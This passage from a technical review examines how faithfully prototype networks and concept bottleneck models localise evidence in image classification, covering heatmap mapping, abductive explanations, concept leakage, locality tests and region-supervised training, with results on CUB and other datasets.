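Two per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 1,000 pixels, roughly one square of a 7 by 7 grid. The deletion scores for enlargement therefore show that deleting approximately the square under the best-matching location left the match almost intact.

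The bottom rows show how this can mislead a user. Someone who looked at the enlarged maps would conclude that half of ProtoTree's matches were on branches and sky, and might reject the network. With PRP, nearly all of these matches involved the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work with the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's imprecise highlights hid its reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

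However, PRP doesn't prove that the network ignores the background. A patch passes the test if just 5% of its highlighted pixels touch the bird, so the other 95% could be leaves. Deleting PRP's top 2% of pixels still left ProtoTree with much of its similarity. The prototypes' similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after about 7% of the image was deleted. That is a small share of the image, as Luo and colleagues' work would suggest, but several times the area the patch displays.

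The differences were smaller for ProtoPNet, for which the researchers cropped the images to the bird. With a ResNet-50, 8.8% of test patches seemed to lie on the background with enlargement and 8.0% with PRP. When a bird fills most of the frame, even a badly placed highlight usually lands on it, so cropped photographs are a poor test of whether a highlight is in the right place. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet inherited the enlargement step from ProtoPNet's code and may have the same fault.

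### Evidence that no box can show

Some evidence, like the brightness of a scan, is spread over the entire image, so no box could mark it. In an experiment reported in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, researchers picked 100 of the 200 CUB species at random and saved their photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNets on these photographs together with those of the other 100 species, using a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-19.

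Compressed test images from those species matched their prototypes strongly, and the highlights looked sensible. When the researchers showed the networks uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the similarity scores fell sharply. The networks had evidently learned to treat compression traces as part of the species' appearance, but a user could not tell this from a box around a wing. The same problem could arise in practice, because hospitals and websites often save images in different ways, and most images of a class may come from one source.

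In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers altered selected patches of a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before, but the network still named the species correctly. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows that people can also manipulate prototype explanations deliberately.

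*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, still lists inaccurate visualisation as an obstacle to interpreting them. It also recommends making controlled changes to the image, such as altering a colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds.

### Mapping scores through the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues' own network, PixPNet, replaces enlargement with a map based on the architecture. The software calculates the exact receptive field of every location, then writes each location's score over its entire field on a blank heatmap. Where fields overlap, it keeps the highest score, to match the network's maximum pooling.

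Suppose the map $[3,1,0,0]$ belongs to a row of four image squares, and each location depends on its own square and the ones next to it. The score of 3 depends on the first two squares and the score of 1 on the first three, so giving each square the highest score that depends on it produces $[3,3,1,0]$. If every location depended on the whole image, the result would be $[3,3,3,3]$, which would be correct but would not show where the evidence was.

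The mapping is therefore useful only if the receptive field is small, so PixPNet takes its features from earlier layers. The next table gives PixPNet's accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs. It also shows how many pixels the researchers had to restore to a random image, in the order given by each heatmap, to recover the original similarity score.

| Backbone and layer | Mean receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, new map | Pixels needed, enlargement |
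|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% |

The new map did better with every backbone. The method partly guarantees this, because restoring the full receptive field of the best match must bring back its score. The enlarged maps had no such guarantee. They could require restoring 84% of an image, even though the average receptive field covers less than 10%, which shows how badly they can rank the pixels.

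On this ResNet-50, PRP needed all of the pixels and so did worse than enlargement, but it did better than enlargement on a different ResNet-50 in Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion test. The tests also differed, so neither result settles how far to trust PRP.

Among the VGG networks, shrinking the receptive field from 70.4% of the image to 9.7% lowered accuracy by almost five points. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only prototype network that truly localizes to object parts, but their own criticism applies to the version they include with a ResNeXt backbone and a mean receptive field of 100%. The claim is convincing only for the smallest fields. Even there, the map shows which pixels could have influenced the score but doesn't identify which of them did.

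### What a guarantee requires

A user may also want to know whether the displayed evidence is enough for the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented classifier for two kinds of penguin to show that a prototype network's usual explanation is often not enough for the prediction.

The classifier has five prototypes, and a photograph activates them at 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The weights for "emperor penguin" are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0, and those for "royal penguin" are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15. The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation that includes only the strongest match shows a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. But another photograph could have activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. Its strongest match would be the same beak with the same similarity, but it would score 137 for emperor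 and 115 for royal.

An abductive latent explanation rules out such cases. It is a set of similarity values, and any image with those values must get the same class. In the simplest version, the algorithm adds prototypes in order of activation and, after each one, checks the worst case for the predicted class. Here, adding the second-strongest match, an emperor's neck patch with a similarity of 3, is enough. The remaining activations can't exceed 3, so even in the worst case royal scores 95 and emperor 81.

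A more detailed version works with pairs of one location and one prototype, and uses geometry to set limits on the values it leaves out. For example, if a feature vector is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from a second, the vector must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. The algorithm adds pairs until no other class can win, then removes every pair it can without allowing another class to win. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) aims to extend the approach to networks that measure similarity in other ways.

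The guarantee is that certain similarities at certain locations in the feature map are sufficient for the class. But the values at each of those locations may depend on the whole photograph, so a box drawn around the corresponding part may not show the region the network used.

Soria and colleagues computed these explanations for ProtoPNets trained on several datasets, with VGG and ResNet-type backbones. The table gives the average size of an explanation, counted in prototypes for the simple version and in pairs for the distance-based version.

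| Dataset | Prototypes, correct predictions | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| Oxford Pet | 68 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB | 217 | 671 | 98,000 |

Showing the ten strongest prototypes was therefore usually not enough to guarantee the prediction. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading in this sense. They concede that explanations with thousands of parts are too large to use, but see this as a finding about the networks rather than a fault in the method.

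The explanations are probably this large partly because of the method. The simple version lets every unlisted activation take any value up to the limit, including combinations that no photograph could produce, so proving the prediction may take more evidence than the network needs in practice. Still, the sizes for wrong predictions are hard to dismiss. When the CUB network misidentified a bird, the only explanation the algorithm could verify was the complete list of 98,000 location-prototype pairs (49 locations times 2,000 prototypes).

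## What a concept score may contain besides the concept

A highlight can mark exactly the pixels that produced a concept score without showing what the score measures. If a photograph of a goldfinch gets a high score for "black wing", a user will probably conclude that the network found a black wing and used it to predict the species. This conclusion can be wrong because of proxy evidence, leakage or a bypass.

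Proxy evidence is anything that tends to occur together with the concept. A male goldfinch in summer has a black cap as well as black wings, so a concept head for black wings that detected the cap instead would score most of these birds correctly, even when a leaf hid the wings. The background can be a proxy too, as when a head for webbed feet responds to water.

Leakage concerns the exact value of the score. Suppose crows and blackbirds both have black wings, and the network gives crows a score of 0.95 and blackbirds 0.85. A user would read both as "black wing present", but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. If $C_i$ is the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ its score and $Y$ the class, leakage means that

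$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the two species are equally common, the true label reveals nothing about which one is in the picture, while the score reveals one bit, which is enough to settle it.

With a bypass, the classifier receives information that the displayed scores lack. The best-known example is the concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and a probability $p_i$ that the concept is there. The user sees $p_i$, but the classifier receives the mixture

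$$\hat c_i=p_i\,c_i^+ +(1-p_i)\,c_i^-.$$

If a crow and a blackbird both have $p_i=1$ for "black wing", but their "present" vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the classifier can separate them using a difference the user never sees. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe this as leakage by design. Many papers also use "leakage" for bypasses.

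### Early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps for individual concepts in bottlenecks trained on CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. They suspected that saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps alone were weak evidence. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method to draw the maps and found the same pattern. It also noted that the bird's eye often contributed to unrelated concepts.

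Margeloiu and colleagues found stronger evidence of leakage in knee X-rays, where they trained bottlenecks with a single concept to predict the severity of arthritis. For one of the ten concepts, predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, but a jointly trained network that passed on only its score for that concept had an error of 0.44. With all ten concepts, the joint network's error was 0.42. The single score, which was supposed to describe one feature of the knee, was therefore almost as informative about the grade as all ten scores together.

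Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied how a network can predict a concept from a proxy, meaning another feature that tends to appear with it. They removed the bill from one CUB photograph, and an Inception-v3 network still predicted three concepts about the bill with high confidence. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three. They then generated pictures of 3D shapes in which a torus appeared exactly when an icosphere (a faceted ball) did. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures recognised the torus in 99.5% of new pictures where the shapes appeared independently, but its accuracy for the icosphere was 43.1%, because it had learned the torus, the easier shape, and used it to predict both.

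An ordinary test set would not reveal this fault, because it has the same correlations as the training set. Giving more weight to training pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. In CUB, blue foreheads and blue crowns are among the most strongly correlated concepts, so pictures with only one of them are rare.

### Three measures of locality

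Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether a concept score depends only on the region needed to judge the concept. They call this property locality and measure it in three ways. Here, $g_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$ on image $x$.

Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that anyone can cause from outside the region:

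$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x'}|g_j(x')-g_j(x)|,$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts and $x'$ must match $x$ inside concept $j$'s region. Despite the name, this is a measure of sensitivity to distant pixels, not of class information in the score. Locality intervention uses the same formula, but $x'$ must be another image from the dataset with the same label for concept $j$. Locality masking covers part of the image and compares the change in the score when the mask hides the concept's own region with the change when it hides the region of an unrelated concept. A score with good locality should change a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

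The researchers measured locality leakage on simple pictures with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so one position held no information about the shape at another. Convolutional networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, yet their locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Leakage in seven-layer networks was still 1.0 when the researchers held the number of parameters or the receptive field of the convolutions constant. Depth did not increase leakage in small networks without convolutions.

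Changes to training did little to reduce locality leakage. Networks trained for 30 or more passes through the data reached perfect accuracy but had a leakage of at least 0.9. Strong weight decay lowered leakage to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

These numbers are a worst case, because the search may produce pictures that no camera would. Raman and colleagues found that they could still change scores greatly when they penalised large alterations. They did not use the measure on bird photographs, where it would have a further problem. An unrestricted search could paint a second yellow wing onto the sky, and a perfect wing detector should respond to it.

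More varied training data improved locality intervention. When the training set contained half of the available combinations of concepts, the measure fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. But the measure misses a proxy that always occurs with the concept. If black wings and black caps always occurred together and a network recognised the wings by the caps, images with the same wing label would get the same score and the measure would be zero.

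A theorem in the paper explains why such proxies are tempting. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values each predict an unknown concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. If each value occurs with a probability of at least $\beta$, a predictor that never looks at the unknown concept can have an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten such clues to a tail's colour, each present in 30% of images and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is $0.05+0.7^{10}$, or about 8%. This figure is only a guide, because the proof multiplies probabilities as if the clues were independent, and a bird's markings are not.

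### What happens when the part disappears

The masking results are the most relevant to real photographs. For CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around a body part, and the table shows the average change in concept scores, which run from 0 to 1. ProbCBM is a variant of the CEM that represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors.

| Dataset and network | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
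|---|---|---|
| Shapes, seven-layer bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB, seven-layer bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, Label-Free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, seven-layer bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the tail had little effect on the score for a tail concept, about the same as hiding another part. Filling the hidden area with average values instead of black gave similar results.

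The ordinary bottleneck for shapes had the worst possible locality leakage, 1.000, but the best result in the masking test. The CEM had lower locality leakage, 0.724, yet masking an unrelated shape changed its scores almost as much as masking the relevant one. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs partly because of their lower locality leakage. The masking results don't support that advice for CUB, where these networks' scores hardly change whatever is masked, even the concept itself.

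Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, ran a similar test on bottlenecks that get their concepts from other AI models. They zeroed the pixels in a box around the relevant body part and compared the concept score before and after. With a ResNet-50 on CUB, Label-Free CBM kept 87.2% of its score and VLG-CBM, which learns from the output of an object detector, kept 90.4%. The researchers' own network, trained to tie concepts to regions, kept 79.3%. On ImageNet pictures of animals, the figures were 93.6%, 98.7% and 88.4%.

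These percentages understate how much the scores respond to the covered part, because the researchers passed each raw score through a sigmoid, which turns a raw score of zero into 0.5. Their averages for Label-Free CBM imply a fall from about 0.86 to 0.75, or from roughly 1.8 to 1.1 in the raw score. The evidence inside the box therefore mattered, but more than half of the raw score remained without it. The test also didn't include boxes over unrelated parts for comparison, so the black box itself may have caused some of the fall.

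### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

If concept scores depend so little on the parts they are named after, their information must come from elsewhere. Saralajew and colleagues try to trace its source in their audit, starting with the labels.

The bottlenecks in the audit matched about 95% of the class-level labels, whereas a network that reproduced exactly what the annotators recorded would match only about 82%. Annotator error may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably arises because the networks recognise the species and predict its typical features. Every species has its own combination of class-level labels, so a network that always recognised the species could predict every label correctly without detecting individual features such as the beak.

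The per-image labels contain much less information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues gave three kinds of classifier the true per-image labels for the 112 concepts, but not the images. The best, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time. That is well above the 0.5% expected from random guessing, but well below the accuracy of published concept bottleneck models, which often exceeds 70%.

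The 37.5% figure is a reference point that can be exceeded. Annotators' mistakes make the labels less useful to a classifier, and the labels record only yes or no, while a network can detect exactly how yellow a breast is or how far a stripe extends. Using such detail is reasonable, but a user who sees "yellow breast: 0.93" can't tell that the last digit is helping to identify the species.

#### Probing the scores

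To find out how much information the displayed scores contain, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the species from the exact scores, from the same scores rounded to yes or no, and, for the CEM, from the vectors its classifier receives. The networks had a ResNet-18 backbone. The table gives species accuracy in per cent.

| Network and training labels | Network itself | Exact scores | Rounded scores | Hidden vectors |
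|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | n/a |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Joint bottleneck, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | n/a |

The difference between the first two columns is meant to measure the bypass. For the CEM with per-image labels, it is 15 points. The probe on the hidden vectors recovers the missing accuracy, so the information was in the part of the CEM that users don't see. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the classifier receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees 112.

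The CEM's 7-point gap with class-level labels is less certain. The joint bottleneck has a gap of almost 4 points, although in the standard design its classifier receives only the concept scores. Some of that gap probably arises because the classifier is trained with the network and the probe is trained afterwards, and the same may be true of the CEM.

Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 shows how much information is in their exact values. With per-image labels, accuracy falls by 13 points for the CEM and 5 for the joint bottleneck. With class-level labels, accuracy barely falls, but the scores still leak class information. Even after rounding, they identify about 69% of the birds, because the network has learned to reproduce each species' combination of labels. Rounding therefore doesn't keep class information out when the labels themselves encode the class.

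#### Restricting the network to small patches

In the audit, the researchers then varied how much of the image could affect each feature vector. A BagNet is a convolutional network designed with a small receptive field. In BagNet-33, each feature vector depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The concept heads compared the feature vector at every location with a learned vector for the concept and kept the highest similarity as the score. The researchers trained the heads only on class-level concept labels, froze them, and used a linear probe to measure how well the scores predicted the species.

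| Backbone | Patch width in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Replacing the ResNet-50 with BagNet-33 lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet's scores came from context beyond a local patch. They note that BagNet-33's species accuracy of 43% is close to what the true concept labels support.

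The direction of the result is convincing, but the 43% and 37.5% figures are less comparable than they seem, because the 43% comes from a network trained on class-level labels and the 37.5% from per-image labels. When the researchers trained the same BagNet on per-image labels, its scores identified only 25% of the birds. They also acknowledge that changing the backbone changes more than the receptive field. A smaller patch makes it harder to recognise a wing's shape or a pattern that extends across the body, so some of the lost accuracy probably came from legitimate evidence.

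Training BagNet-33 jointly on species and concepts raised the species accuracy of its scores from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The classification loss evidently made the scores reflect species more and concepts less. Replacing the separate projection for each concept with a shared one lowered species accuracy from 43% to 21% and concept accuracy from 90% to 77%, so the separate projections were necessary for usable scores rather than a source of leakage.

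#### Recognising wings by the head

A score from BagNet-33 comes from one known patch, so a localization test can show which part of the bird produced it without relying on heatmaps, which are open to doubt. Saralajew and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of its best patch was within about 34 pixels of the annotated part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
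|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

When trained on class-level labels, the network mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This lowers the loss because species are easy to tell apart by their heads, and the species determines every class-level label.

Per-image labels reduced the problem because they vary between pictures of the same species, but they did not fix it, especially for legs and tails. A stricter test used pairs of concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly. The best patch was closer to the correct part in 57% of cases with per-image labels and 52% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%. A small receptive field limits how much of the image one score can use, but the labels still determine which patch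 is most useful.

#### Blurring the evidence

Finally, the researchers blurred the body part that each concept named. This lowered BagNet-33's scores, which run from −1 to 1, by 0.437 on average. Blurring a random area lowered them by only about 0.08, but blurring an unrelated body part lowered them by about 0.28. When the named part was blurred, scores fell by 0.755 for concepts about the head and by 0.135 for all others, which fits the finding that the head often stood in for other parts.

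Blurring the correct part lowered the CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, by 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them by 0.031. Yet blurring the correct part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user comparing the concept's score before and after would see almost no reason for the new prediction. The hidden vectors probably explain the changed predictions, although small changes in many other scores could also have contributed.

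The two networks used different backbones, croppings and score scales, so 0.437 and 0.034 are not directly comparable. The comparison within the CEM alone shows the problem, and it agrees with the masking test by Raman and colleagues.

### The case for some leakage

The strongest reply is *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* by Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), one of the inventors of the CEM. It starts from the fact that lists of concepts are rarely complete. If nobody labelled "scales", a network that uses only the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. The classifier has to get the missing information somehow, or the network will be too inaccurate to use.

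Whether CUB's concepts are complete, meaning sufficient to identify the species, depends on the labels. The class-level labels identify every species, so Espinosa Zarlenga had to remove all but 22 of the 112 concepts to create an incomplete task. With those 22, a bottleneck whose classifier learned from the true concept labels, which limits leakage, reached 47.6% species accuracy. A hybrid network that added 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well as the bottleneck did.

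The obvious danger is that the classifier will ignore the named concepts and rely on the other 500 numbers. This happened with ordinary training, where correcting the hybrid's concept scores did not improve its species predictions. The proposed remedy is an extra loss,

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $g(x\mid C:=c)$ is the bottleneck after every concept has been set to its true value $c$, $f$ is the classifier and $L_y$ is the usual classification loss. Since the true concepts are already supplied, the unnamed part $R$ is most useful when it contains what they leave out. Under suitable assumptions, minimising this loss maximises $I(Y;R\mid C)$, the information about the class that $R$ adds to the concepts.

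Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if $R$ supplies this missing information while the information about each concept stays in the part that a user can edit. The loss directly encourages only the first condition. The argument for the second is that training tends to find simple solutions, and using the edited value is simpler than learning to encode the same concept again elsewhere.

The experiments partly support this. When the hybrid network was trained with the extra loss, correcting its concepts improved its accuracy. For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights in its classifier included, on average, 4.3 of the five that mattered most in the bottleneck with little leakage. The overlap was 4.5 between two copies of that bottleneck trained from different random starting values, and only 2.0 between the bottleneck and a hybrid trained without the extra loss.

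This is good evidence that a network with a bypass can still respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that its concepts explain its predictions. Five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones combined, and the 26-point gain in accuracy shows that the unnamed numbers determined many of the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that no network can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. The second claim seems too strong, because the concept scores in a bottleneck without leakage or a bypass account for its prediction even when that prediction is wrong. With a linear classifier, the hybrid could at least display the total contribution of its unnamed numbers, so the user would know how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained.

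Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but argue that researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Neither paper fully settles whether corrections are safe, because the audit did not test them, and the defence tested whether they improve accuracy but not whether the original scores came from the right part of the bird.

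Relying on proxy evidence can also be reasonable. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow by its bill can correctly say that its hidden tail is black. Raman and colleagues suggest that networks may learn to make the same kind of inference because some CUB photographs hide the tail while the label still gives its colour. If "black tail" means that this kind of bird has a black tail, the head is legitimate evidence for it. But the score appears next to a photograph, often with a highlight, and a user who corrects it after looking at the tail assumes that it describes the tail in the picture. Class-level labels instead train the network to predict the tail colour of the species.

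## Region supervision, local features and contributions that add up

A label such as "black tail" doesn't include the tail's location, so a concept head can learn to predict the label from the bird's head. To supply the location, Yan and colleagues train their network, EA-CBM (Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model), on pictures in which people have marked the part that each concept describes.

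Other researchers change the network instead of the labels. Proto-BagNets compute each feature vector from a small patch of the image, so pixels far from the patch can't affect that vector. FaCT lets distant pixels have an effect but calculates how much each pixel contributes to a concept and how much each concept contributes to the class.

### Training with marked regions

EA-CBM applies a 1×1 convolution to the patch tokens of a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-L/14, to get one map per concept. The mean of each map is that concept's score. The scores are rescaled and passed to a linear classifier, so the weighted maps add up to the class score apart from some constants. Training updates the transformer's last block, the concept filters and the classifier. Three of the training losses use the marked regions, but the finished network needs only the image.

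Region-filter matching links a region to the right concept. It averages the feature vectors inside the region into one vector $r$ and compares $r$ with the filters $w_d$ of all concepts that have a label for that image:

$$L_{\text{match}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(r,w_c)/\tau}}{\sum_d e^{\cos(r,w_d)/\tau}}.$$

The loss is low when the region resembles the filter of its own concept $c$ more than any other filter. In the example with four locations, suppose people marked the third and fourth as striped. Their average vector is $(0,1.5)$, which points the same way as the stripe filter $(0,1)$ and at a right angle to the yellow filter $(1,0)$. With the researchers' setting of $\tau=0.12$, the loss is almost 0. It would be at least 0.69 if the two filters were identical, so the loss also favors different filters for different concepts.

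With this formula, the losses for two concepts that describe the same part can't both be low. A yellow, striped wing has one average vector, which serves as $r$ for both "yellow" and "striped", and each concept's loss is low only if its own filter matches that vector better than the other's does.

Spatial grounding controls where the map is positive. Write $\tilde e$ for the concept map without its constant. The loss is

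$$L_{\text{grnd}}=\tfrac12\Big[\underset{\text{inside}}{\text{mean}}\ \log(1+e^{-\tilde e/\tau_g})+\underset{\text{outside}}{\text{mean}}\ \log(1+e^{\tilde e/\tau_g})\Big],$$

where "inside" and "outside" refer to the marked region. If the stripes map is $[0,1,2,1]$ and the region is again the last two locations, the loss is about 1.4 with $\tau_g=0.2$. Nearly all of it comes from outside the region, mostly from the value of 1 at the second location. Because the two means are separate, a small beak counts as much as everything around it.

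These two losses shape the map, but they don't ensure that the score depends on the marked part. The patch tokens of a transformer exchange information, so the token over a wing can also contain information about the head. Matched perturbations address this problem. During training, the software covers the concept's region with a mixture of blurred image, average colours and noise. In separate copies of the picture, it covers control regions of similar size, which are either other marked parts or the same outline shifted elsewhere on the object. If $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_c$ are the resulting changes in the concept score for the target and a control, the loss for one pair is

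$$L_{\text{pert}}=\log(1+e^{\delta-(\Delta_c-\Delta_t)})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{\delta+\Delta_t})+\tfrac12\,h(\Delta_c).$$

The first term favours a larger fall in the score when the target is covered than when the control is covered, the second favours a fall when the target is covered, and $h$ penalises any change when the control is covered. With $\delta=0.25$, the loss is about 0.66 if covering the wing lowers the wing score by 1 and covering the control lowers it by 0.2. The loss rises to about 1.27 if covering the control also lowers the score by 1. The alignment loss that Sacha and colleagues used for prototype networks has no such control.

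#### Better maps from few annotations

Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other concept bottleneck models, all on the same backbone. They measured how often a box around the map's brightest point reaches the named part. The table gives this measure, the Concept Trustworthiness Score, as a percentage.

| Dataset | Best competitor | EA-CBM, no region losses | EA-CBM, 5% annotated | EA-CBM, fully annotated |
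|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 56.2 | 17.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 |
| Pascal-Part (animals and objects) | 59.5 | 35.6 | 80.9 | 89.7 |
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 56.0 | 39.9 | 68.8 | 83.2 |
| MonuMAI (building façades) | 64.5 | 49.2 | 67.9 | 91.0 |
| FunnyBirds (computer-generated birds) | 88.2 | 33.2 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3 | 64.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The gains over the best competitor range from 8.6 points on CelebA to 42.2 on CUB. The 5% column shows results when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and marked regions (200 photographs for CUB and 53 for MonuMAI) and the rest had only class labels. Needing so few marked images makes the method much more practical, since marking regions takes the most work. The region losses lowered classification accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

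The size of the gains is not surprising, because the score measures localization, which the matching and grounding losses directly train. But marked regions alone don't explain the result. PGCM, a competing method that divides the image into parts, also learned from marked regions and scored 51.7% on CUB.

The score is also lenient because the box is large and, except on CUB, only has to touch the marked region. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would give lower numbers. But EA-CBM also had a large advantage on parts that covered less than 1% of the image. It located 83.8% of them, while three of its strongest competitors located between 38.8% and 52.1%.

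The localization score includes only images where the concept is present, so a head for "yellow wing" that responded to wings of any colour could get a perfect score. Mean average precision would reveal this fault, because it measures how well a concept score separates images with the concept from images without it. On CUB, mean average precision was 32.0% with the region losses and 32.8% without them. The losses raised the localization score by about 80 points but did not make the network any better at recognising the bird's attributes, though CUB's noisy labels may hide some improvement.

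#### Looking at the right part without depending on it

Yan and colleagues also tested which parts of the picture the concept scores depend on. They covered the concept's region with the average colour of the rest of the picture, which the network had not seen used as a filling in training, and compared the effect with covering areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. The drop rate is the share of cases in which the score fell more when the concept's own region was covered than when another area was. If the score depended equally on both, the drop rate would be about 50%. The table shows what each loss contributed on CUB.

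| Region losses | Concept Trustworthiness Score | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbations only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

With matching and grounding, almost every map peaked at the right part, but the drop rate barely changed. The perturbation loss alone made the scores depend on the right parts, though most maps still peaked elsewhere, presumably because the transformer carried information about the part to other tokens. Each row comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A network can therefore learn to produce well-placed maps without relying on the places they mark.

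Adding the perturbation loss to the other two losses raised the drop rate by 29.5 points on CUB but only 2.5 points on FunnyBirds, where it was already high. The full network's drop rate ranged from 78.2% on PACO-LVIS to 100% on CelebA, and on all six datasets it was higher than the rates of PGCM and the two other competitors tested. But on three of the datasets, PGCM had a larger difference between the two kinds of drop, relative to the control drop.

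The removal test resembles the perturbation loss, although it fills the removed region differently, so a good result was to be expected here too. That matters less than it does for localization, because dependence on the right region is the property the researchers want. However, covering a wing hides its colour, pattern and shape together, so a "yellow wing" score that really measured the pattern would also pass. The class loss also helps to train the concept scores, so their exact values may still leak information about the species, which none of the tests measures.

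The evidence for convolutional networks is more limited. With CLIP's ResNet-50, whose last feature map has 7 by 7 locations, EA-CBM's localization score was 6.9 to 23.0 points better than the best competitor's. However, its species accuracy on CUB was 54.3%, below the 67.1% of a linear classifier on the same backbone's features. Yan and colleagues report no removal test for this backbone.

### Small receptive fields

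BagNets, which Saralajew and colleagues used in their audit, keep the receptive field small by replacing most of a ResNet's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found that patches of 33 by 33 pixels were enough for a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. BagNets process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for a ResNet-50, because they shrink the grid less between layers.

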